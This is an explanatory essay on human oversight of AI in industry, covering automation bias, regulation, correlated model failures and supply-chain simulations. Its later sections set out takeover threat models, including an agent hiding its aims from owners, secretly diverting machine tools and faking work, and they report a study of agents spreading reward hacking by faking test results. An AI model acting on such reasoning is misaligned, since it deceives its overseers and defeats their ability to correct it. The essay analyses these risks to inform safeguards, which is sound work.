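Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to less than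 50%.

An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying yes than people who worked without one. Their overall performance stayed the same, so an employer who tracked only performance would have missed the shift. Experts told the cases apart better than novices did, but the recommendations lowered their threshold for saying yes just as much.

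The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found it and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, specialists did tasks that resembled their real work. Three of the nine also had specialists do such tasks, and they found much weaker bias than the rest. Many of the others paid members of the public on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had little reason to check carefully, to judge such things as whether a criminal would reoffend.

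Overreliance therefore seems to depend heavily on the job. A chemical plant operator who could be hurt by a mistake has a strong reason to check carefully. A freight reviewer who must clear 30 decisions an hour, and sees about one serious error a week, is more like the online worker. None of these experiments took place in a control room or a freight office, so the effect there could be much larger or smaller.

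An AI system could explain each decision, and a language model will readily write a plausible explanation for every route. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

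According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations work better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If the pump plant's agent explains that it changed supplier because the usual one had no bearings, the planner can check that with a phone call. But if the freight system explains that it sent flour by the northern line to minimise delays across the whole network, a reviewer would have to solve the routing problem again to check. As companies delegate larger decisions, more of the explanations will be as hard to check as the freight system's.

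People also rely less on bad advice if they have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. But a reviewer who works out every route independently will need much longer than two minutes.

### What a review costs

Thorough oversight costs money. In the freight illustration, if a reviewer costs $30 an hour, each two-minute review costs $1 and checking everything costs about $10,000 an hour. If the reviewers catch all ten serious errors in that hour, the company pays about $1,000 to prevent each one.

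Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs the company. If a lost delivery means a $500 refund, the company saves money by letting it happen. A rival that checks only 1% spends about $100 an hour on review, so it can charge almost a dollar less per delivery, and its lorries leave sooner. Customers will probably notice the price and the speed long before they notice the error rate. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of pressure across whole economies.

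Competition can either punish or reward careful oversight, depending on who pays for mistakes. A hospital that doesn't get its medicine may lose far more than $500. If a court made the company pay $5,000 for each serious error, full review would cost $10,000 an hour and prevent $50,000 in losses over the same hour, and the rival would be at a disadvantage.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for other kinds of control

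Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that the company has to choose between 334 reviewers and four. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the opposite extreme to approving every action is complete reliance on the AI's own judgement about safety. They want engineers to use the many methods in between, most of which come from older fields such as cybersecurity and accident prevention:

- An audit tests the system before the company uses it, and again at intervals.
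- Monitoring alerts a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour, for example when it suddenly sends twice as many lorries north.
- A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when it malfunctions. The freight company might go back to a fixed timetable.
- A circuit breaker halts the system, as on stock exchanges, which adopted new ones after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
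- Limited access rights give the system only the permissions it needs. The routing software can assign lorries but can't alter a hospital's priority or pay a supplier.
- Reversible actions allow people to undo what the system has done.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simple, reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones, and that an AI could pass a decision to a person when it is unsure. They aren't very worried about speed, because narrow automatic tools already handle the parts of running a nuclear reactor that are too fast for people, who keep control of the plant as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more of their working time specifying exactly what a system should do.

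Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under human control mostly because of market pressure, and their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by cutting safety, as they did with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. They think this happened because companies could leave other people to bear the harm, and that it stopped once regulation made that impossible. They exclude military AI from the argument.

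Two of their safeguards greatly improve the outcome in the freight example. Suppose a faulty update raises serious errors from ten an hour to 500. The four reviewers, still checking a random 1%, now find about five an hour. The company sets a circuit breaker to halt new departures if the reviewers find three serious errors within an hour. On average, they find the third about 36 minutes after the update, when the system has made about 300 serious errors. Without the breaker, it would make 12,000 in a day. At the normal error rate, chance alone would trip the breaker only about once every three months.

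The company also makes its decisions reversible by arranging the network so that planners can redirect any lorry for two hours after it leaves. When the breaker trips, all the misrouted lorries can still be redirected. Nobody knows which they are, because the system has made about 6,000 decisions since the update and reviewing them would take 200 hours. So the planners undo them all and return to the last plan made before the update. They lose many good routes along with the bad ones, but most towns get their deliveries only a few hours late. With this design, four reviewers can contain a fault that would otherwise have taken hundreds of people to catch.

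### Errors that nobody sees or can undo

The same safeguards do almost nothing about the ten serious errors that the system makes in an ordinary hour. Ten errors are too few to trip the breaker. Planners could reverse any of them within two hours, but only if somebody noticed in time, and the hospital may not realise that its medicine is missing until the next morning.

People can miss some errors even when they look for them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI tool that a company called Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was no help in warning the doctor. Epic's tests had the same flaw, so they didn't reveal the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing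 to improve, but they concede that it can't yet reliably catch mistakes like this.

Industrial decisions that seem reasonable individually can cause harm when combined. For example, a freight system might send each lorry by the cheapest route and slowly empty the only warehouse that serves an island. A reviewer who checks routes one at a time would approve them all. A monitoring system would catch the problem only if someone had set it to track that warehouse's stock.

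Physical production is also hard to reverse. A company can cancel an order for steel, but it can't restore steel that has already been cut, and milk spoils while planners decide where to send it. Even stopping can do damage. Bainbridge pointed out that operators can shut down some processes, whereas a crew has to keep an aircraft flying while they work out what is wrong. Freight falls between these cases. A breaker that stops lorries for an hour is a nuisance, but a two-week stop could leave towns short of food. The longer the stoppage, the more the company depends on people who can still plan routes without the software.

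This makes the self-driving example less reassuring. It covers only four companies, and car crashes are unusually visible. When a driverless car hits someone, everyone can see what happened and which company was responsible. If an AI chooses a pump seal that fails after eight years, customers may never connect the failure to the AI, and then they won't penalise the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that customers often can't judge safety and want regulation to fill the gap, but regulators also need to be able to trace the error.

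The reply also depends on a prediction that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI to help them. If that is right, someone can always understand a system well enough to set sensible thresholds. If it is wrong, monitoring and audits would weaken most, because the people designing them have to know what a mistake looks like. Limits on access would remain more effective, because a plant manager can deny an agent access to the furnace without understanding its plan, although the agent will be less useful without that access.

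### The European Union's postponed rules

The law could push companies towards safeguards of this kind. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it, halt it in a safe state and stay aware of automation bias.

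Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the freight example, the developer could add an on-screen warning, but the freight company would still set the two-minute target.

Effective oversight will also depend a good deal on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The freight company could pass a checklist by showing that it has a stop button. In an experiment, an inspector might slip bad routes into a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer approves.

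As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to anyone. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

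The duties will not apply to many systems even after those dates. The rules exempt a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. Public authorities must bring even older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Since power plants and grids last for decades, a private operator that installs an AI controller in 2027 could run it for a long time without meeting Article 14.

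The Act also defines high-risk industrial AI narrowly. For critical infrastructure, it covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to draft guidelines, classes an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that forecasts electricity demand. It also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to any harm is indirect, even though the Commission accepts that mistakes in these forecasts could affect the stability of the supply.

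That leaves out much of what worries people about industrial AI. Food distribution isn't on the list, so the freight system would probably fall outside it. Under the European Union's amending regulation, an AI whose sole purpose is automation or optimisation also has no safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, and courts may have to decide how far that rule extends.

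According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the amending regulation moved most of the AI rules for machinery, including factory machines, into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Montana's law and the joint guidance

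The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system wholly or partly controls. Whoever deploys the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). It is already in force, though it is much weaker than its first draft.

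The Act requires this policy "after deploying the system" but sets no deadline or penalty. The requirement applies only to AI that makes, or plays a substantial part in, a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. A company can meet the requirement with a plan it has already prepared under federal rules.

The original bill would have addressed the problem Bainbridge described. It required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. An early text from the Montana Legislature (2025) also required them to have a plan for running the facility without the AI, test it, and review it every year. Legislators removed both duties before the bill passed. A Montana water company can therefore comply with the law by having a written policy,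 even if nobody on its staff can run the pumps by hand.

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers the use of AI in computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and valves. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise training people to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

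The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They say that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also ask for many of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Operators should set thresholds at which a plant stops using the AI, and ensure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control. They should log what the AI does and know how often its alarms are false. Where possible, a plant should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in.

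The agencies are firmest about large language models, the technology behind most general AI agents. Because these models can invent plausible but false information, according to the guidance, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The agencies consider better explanations promising but leave open whether these would be adequate for a plant. They wrote this a year ago, and models have improved a lot since. The guidance is voluntary, so plant owners can ignore it if they find it too expensive to follow.

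## How one fault could stop many factories and supply lines

A software fault at a plant that nobody can run by hand mainly harms the owner and customers. It becomes a national problem when many plants stop together. That can happen through a common-mode failure, such as a faulty update to a model they all use, or through a cascade, in which one plant stops and its customers run out of parts. An ordinary bug or a fire is enough, without an attacker or a misaligned AI.

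### Twenty plants and one model

Suppose twenty plants mill all of a country's flour, and each has a 1% chance of stopping in any week. On average, there are 0.2 stoppages a week, or about ten a year.

Suppose twenty plants each have a 1% chance of stopping in any given week. If they fail independently, three or more stop in the same week only about once in 1,000 weeks, and the chance that all twenty do is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is small enough to ignore. If all twenty instead use one scheduling model, and faults in that model cause every stoppage, they all stop together in one week out of 100, or about once every two years. The average is 0.2 stopped plants a week in both cases.

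The shared model looks better from week to week because stoppages are rarer. With independent failures, at least one plant stops in about 18% of weeks, so bakers and hauliers regularly practise working around a closed mill. With the shared model, a stoppage comes only once every two years, but it closes every mill at once, and bakers and hauliers have had little practice at coping.

Real plants fall in between. Reliability engineers estimate the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, which they call beta. If beta is 10%, nine stoppages in ten are local, such as a broken conveyor belt. A shared cause would still stop production in 0.1% of weeks, or about once every 19 years, even if the belts never broke.

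Sensible buyers can create this risk without noticing. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off, because its failures are correlated. If one model would stop a plant in 1% of weeks and its rival in 1.5%, every mill owner will prefer the first. Each owner considers only their own mill, not the risk that all the mills stop in the same week and cause a national bread shortage.

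Splitting the plants between two equally good models would help a great deal if the models failed independently. Both would then fail in the same week about once every 190 years. But if the second model failed in 30% of the weeks when the first did, plants across the whole country would stop about once every six years.

### How a stoppage travels

When a stoppage spreads along a supply chain, each company shortens it by the number of days of stock it holds. Suppose a fire closes a bearing factory for ten days. A pump plant has enough bearings for four days, so it stops for six. A maker of milking machines has enough pumps for two days, so it stops for four. Its customers have a week's supply of milking machines, so they are not affected.

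Better forecasting allows smaller reserves, which save money in every normal week but let an unusual stoppage spread further.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems with little slack, small failures will sometimes combine into disasters that nobody foresaw. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies this idea to AI and suggests that a minor disruption in a highly optimised global supply chain could cause a system-wide collapse. Chin gives no evidence for this, and many minor disruptions stop at the first company with enough stock to keep working. The danger is greater when many factories share the same fault. If a fault in one AI model stops every bearing factory at once, pump makers can't switch to another supplier, and all the companies that need bearings run down their stock at the same time.

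### Maersk, CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover

AI caused none of the three outages below, but all of them involved the kinds of dependence that shared AI would create.

In June 2017 malware called NotPetya entered the Danish shipping company Maersk through an update to Ukrainian accounting software that few of its staff had ever used. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, whose main target was Ukraine. The malware disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals and cost the company up to $300 million. Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. During that time staff took bookings on their own phones, and the chairman later said that they had handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand. By luck, only one copy of a crucial network directory survived, in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived.

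The CrowdStrike outage most resembles the twenty plants, because no attack caused it. On 19 July 2024 the American security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one by one, and it took about ten days to get 99% working again. Some customers had stored the keys needed for the repair on servers that had also crashed. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a bad one should reach only a few customers before somebody notices.

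A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover at the end of August 2025 shows how disruption at one company can spread to many others. The British carmaker shut down its systems and made no cars for about five weeks, then restarted in phases from 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Much of the harm fell on suppliers that had plenty of parts but nobody to sell them to. Extra stock doesn't help suppliers in that position. They need cash, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover to support the supply chain.

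### The American outages of November 2026

AI played a part in a run of American outages in November 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, lists a nationwide halt to flights that lasted hours, days without some Microsoft services, and failures at Apple, United Airlines, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials say no coordinated cyberattack was involved. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that officials blame the rush to repair software. The headline of eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) also lists old infrastructure as a cause and describes the repairs as driven by AI.

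*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) explains how this could happen. AI models now find security flaws very quickly, and companies hurry to install repairs, or patches, before attackers can use the same flaws. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that one Anthropic model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said there are too many updates for staff to test each one fully.

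These accounts describe people approving and installing patches under pressure, not AI agents breaking the systems by themselves, so Tangermann's headline goes further than the evidence. The explanation comes mostly from officials and unnamed sources, and may change. If it is correct, these organisations failed in the same month because they had the same reason to hurry, and they may not have shared a broken component.

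### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A country could divide its plants among several AI companies, but that would help only if their models fail at different times. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company or if both were more accurate, even when different companies made them. Buyers who all want the best model may therefore get less variety than the brand names suggest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the number of providers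 can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Twenty good recruiters would also agree about some unsuitable applicants, so not all of this agreement is a fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about question difficulty. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the others right. They would then agree on 76% of questions, even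 if they had nothing in common.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, so these figures, too, are harder to interpret.

Why the models agree affects what a plant owner should buy. If they fail together because they learned from the same data, a simpler control program or an experienced planner might get the decision right. If they fail because the situation is hard, such as a flood that closes four railways, a different model may do no better. None of these tests involved running a plant, and they used models older than those on sale in December 2026.

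### AI agents in simulated supply chains

Researchers often study supply chains with the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Only the retailer sees what shoppers buy, and goods take weeks to arrive. When sales rise a little, each player tends to order extra to be safe, so the factory receives wildly varying orders. This cascade, called the bullwhip effect, begins with misleading orders and can happen without any plant breaking down.

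In Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues' *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), AI agents playing this game with the best combination of model and rules cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. But results varied widely when agents replayed the same game. Over 30 runs, agents based on GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927 and a worst cost of 8,644. With a second model, which the paper examined more closely, the variation between runs grew over time and was largest at the distributor and the factory.

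Long and colleagues asked that model for each order 100 times and used the most common answer, but this did not make the orders steadier. They concluded that the model had a poor ordering strategy, which it repeated each time. Backup copies of the same model may therefore provide little protection. A simple budget limit worked better, cutting costs by 25% to 41% for three models, and extra training made the agents even more reliable.

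*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) describes something closer to a common-mode failure. The same model ran all four companies in a supply chain, and all four received the same warning of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close a port for three days. Only the importer gets its goods through the port, and it benefits slightly from a small extra order. Three of the four models tested ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as a benchmark matched to the expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port doesn't supply them directly.

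The warning raised the average cost for all four models, but the rise was statistically clear only for Claude Opus 5.5 (about 7%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (about 16%). Even when the port did close, the warning didn't save any of the chains money on average. Nobody gave human players the same warning, so people might have overreacted just as much to it. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that AI teams also produce the bullwhip effect, but with much steadier orders than human teams.

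Customers in these games may notice very little. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) describes a small pilot in which some games included a fire that destroyed a supplier's stock and stopped its production for three rounds. With AI agents in charge, the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand across games with and without the fire. But customers got at least 94% of what they ordered in every game, probably because every company started with about two rounds' worth of stock. When Amar repeated some games with identical settings, the size of the swings in orders differed by a factor of up to 17, so the pilot is weak evidence about any particular model.

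### Cheating that spreads between agents

Plants can also acquire a shared weakness when their agents learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

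A milling company with twenty plants could have a similar problem. Suppose an agent at one plant discovers that it can pass a safety inspection by copying last month's temperature readings. If the agents at the other nineteen can see its accepted report, they may do the same. Temperatures would then go unchecked at every plant, and the problem might not be noticed until a hot week.

Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than the reviewer, but only if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

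The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so nobody yet knows how easily bad habits would spread between agents that run factories.

### What it would take to kill people on a mass scale

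Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. None of the outages described above killed anywhere near that many people. To do so, a stoppage would have to affect most of the supply of something essential, such as food, clean water, electricity or medicine. It would also have to last longer than stocks, and there would have to be no adequate manual fallback, meaning the staff, skills, records and equipment needed to keep an operation running without automation. Each of the earlier outages failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

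| Outage | Coverage | Duration | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | One very large shipping company, among other victims | About ten days | Staff moved most cargo by hand, and other shipping lines kept running |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Many industries, but under 1% of Windows computers | Hours to about ten days | Technicians could repair the machines, and most computers never crashed |
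| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | One carmaker and its suppliers | About five weeks | People can wait for a car or buy another make |

Reserves last much longer if people can plan deliveries by hand. Suppose a country can get by on 60% of its normal flour. After the freight software fails, planners working by hand get 40% of the normal amount delivered in the first week, 50% in the second and 60% from then on. The shortfall over those two weeks is 2.1 days of normal supply, so a reserve of that size would be enough, however long the software stayed off. If nobody could plan deliveries by hand, the same reserve would last three and a half days.

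Duration is probably the hardest condition to meet. A bad update usually leaves the machinery intact, and engineers can restore an older version. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, they can do that in one place, without visiting thousands of computers as CrowdStrike's customers had to. A stoppage lasting months would more likely involve damaged equipment. Molten glass can ruin a furnace if it sets inside, and a large electrical transformer often takes more than a year to replace. Fail-safes can prevent some of this damage, but one that halts every plant using a suspect model would itself stop many plants at once, as would a government order to withdraw the model.

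The other conditions could become easier to meet as automation spreads. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (September 2026), Gieger and Metzger wrote that most supply chains still need people to interpret information and act across disconnected systems. They think AI agents could cut the resulting delay from days to minutes. But a person who passes an order between systems can also notice that it makes no sense, and Maersk would have been in much more trouble without people who knew how to book cargo. Gieger and Metzger accept that more autonomy won't automatically make supply chains more resilient. Metzger has little reason to exaggerate that limitation, because he works for SAP, which sells supply chain software.

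### Compounding harms and resilience

Several harms might combine into a catastrophe even without one enormous outage. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument for this into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation; these harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone; and the total damage will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

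Suppose a hospital has a generator and enough diesel for four days. It could manage a week-long power cut if lorries brought more diesel, or a week without lorries if it still had mains electricity. If both happened together, it would lose power after the fourth day. Disinformation could make things worse, for instance if a false rumour about fuel led drivers to empty the filling stations.

The interaction is easy to believe in a case like this, but a hospital losing power is far less severe than millions of deaths or the permanent loss of self-government. Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits. He also makes a more modest point that fits the twenty plants well. An AI that makes fewer mistakes than people can still do more harm overall if each mistake brings down a whole system,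 when a person's mistake would have stopped only one part.

The main reply, from Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on government intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that societies should invest in resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main example is computer worms, programs that spread themselves through networks and did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving their products and patching them more reliably, and some paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict computers in response. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the improvements took time and that teenagers could bring down major websites in the meantime.

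That argument is about deliberate misuse, but it also applies to accidents. In industry, resilience means spare stock, suppliers with different systems, and practised recovery. The milling companies could keep five of the twenty plants on conventional software, which would leave the country with a quarter of its flour in the worst week. They could also switch the shared model off for one shift a month to check that staff can run the plants manually.

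Past outages support this reply, since people contained all three. They don't guarantee that people will contain future ones, because resilience costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and a company that drops it can undercut its rivals. Kapoor and Narayanan also credit patching as one of the practices that brought the worms under control, but hurried patching appears to have caused outages in November 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have so far done little to fund or organise resilience.

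## How a misaligned AI system could exploit control of industry

Unlike most faulty machines, a misaligned AI system might resist repair, because a repair would stop it from achieving the aims it has acquired. Some researchers think such a system could use control of factories, materials and freight to make itself impossible to correct, and eventually to take power from humanity altogether.

Chin complains that most warnings of AI catastrophe are vague about the steps that lead from today's systems to mass harm. Applied to industry, the argument has four premises:

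1. A company or government gives industrial work to a highly capable AI system that has unintended aims.
2. People would correct or stop the system if they understood those aims, which would keep the system from achieving them.
3. Control of industry gives the system resources that it can use to avoid correction.
4. Automated production of energy, chips and machines ends the system's dependence on people.

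If all four are true, the system has a reason to remove people from power and the means to try, and it no longer needs anything from the people it would harm.

### From a full warehouse to a takeover

The second premise can hold even if the system doesn't hate people or fear being switched off. If owners notice that their agent has learned to keep one warehouse full of bearings while other factories stand idle, they will retrain it and send the bearings elsewhere. An agent that plans well could predict this, so its plan for keeping the warehouse full would include keeping the owners from noticing. The same reasoning applies to almost any aim that lasts longer than people take to find a fault. A system whose aim ends with today's production schedule has much less reason to interfere with next week's repairs.

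The best-known general version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, made six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
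- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that do great damage (65%).
- The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The figures are personal judgements, but they help identify where people disagree about industry, which is mostly over the fifth claim. If control of factories and freight raised the probability of that claim from 40% to 80%, the 5% total would double.

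*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds the precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. A system without that knowledge couldn't tell a test from running a real factory, so it couldn't behave well in tests and wait for a better opportunity.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, sets motives aside and asks whether AI systems could win if they turned on people. He assumes each system is only about as capable as a person working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would be equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and could earn money to rent more computers.

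People could respond by switching off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots or weapons. They might use promises or threats to recruit people to own it on paper. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake the work the company expects. In the meantime most of them would behave well, just as rebels often avoid hopeless attacks before a revolution. He doubts that competition between AI developers would help, because the systems might coordinate against everyone else.

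Delegating industry to AI would make several of these steps easier. Karnofsky's systems have to obtain land, machines and money secretly, whereas an agent that runs foundries, pump plants and freight would already use all three in its work. It could order twenty extra machine tools, record them as spare capacity and send them wherever it liked. It would not need a body to do this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as software that can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) say that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure.

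Coordination is the weakest step in Karnofsky's account. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs would coordinate, but hundreds of millions of copies would have to keep a secret while people audited some of them. Karnofsky expects a few to cause trouble early, but doubts that this would make the world stop using AI. The owners of the twenty machine tools could also count their machines, or follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice and not let the agent buy any.

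### Why dependence protects people

An AI system that relies on people to run power stations and repair machines has a reason not to harm them. Suppose the warehouse agent's only aim is to keep the warehouse full for as many years as possible. If it behaves well, its owners will probably replace it after ten years. If it killed the workforce, the electricity would fail within weeks and the agent would stop running. Even if it were certain to succeed in killing them, it would keep the warehouse full for much less time than if it behaved well.

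Now suppose that machines can run and repair everything, and that victory would keep the warehouse full for 1,000 years. An attempt with a 5% chance of success is then worth 50 years on average, and any chance above 1% beats behaving well. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that failure gains the agent nothing and that the agent values a gamble at its average result. In this example, people lose their protection because the economy changes, without any change in the agent's aims.

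An AI system that needed human workers would have more reason to keep them alive than to leave them free, and it might try to rule them. Karnofsky counts enslavement as a defeat for humanity. The technology for directing workers closely could arrive early. Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage before full automation in which manual workers wear cameras and microphones and AI advises them in real time. They describe this as a way to raise output, but say it might reduce people's freedom.

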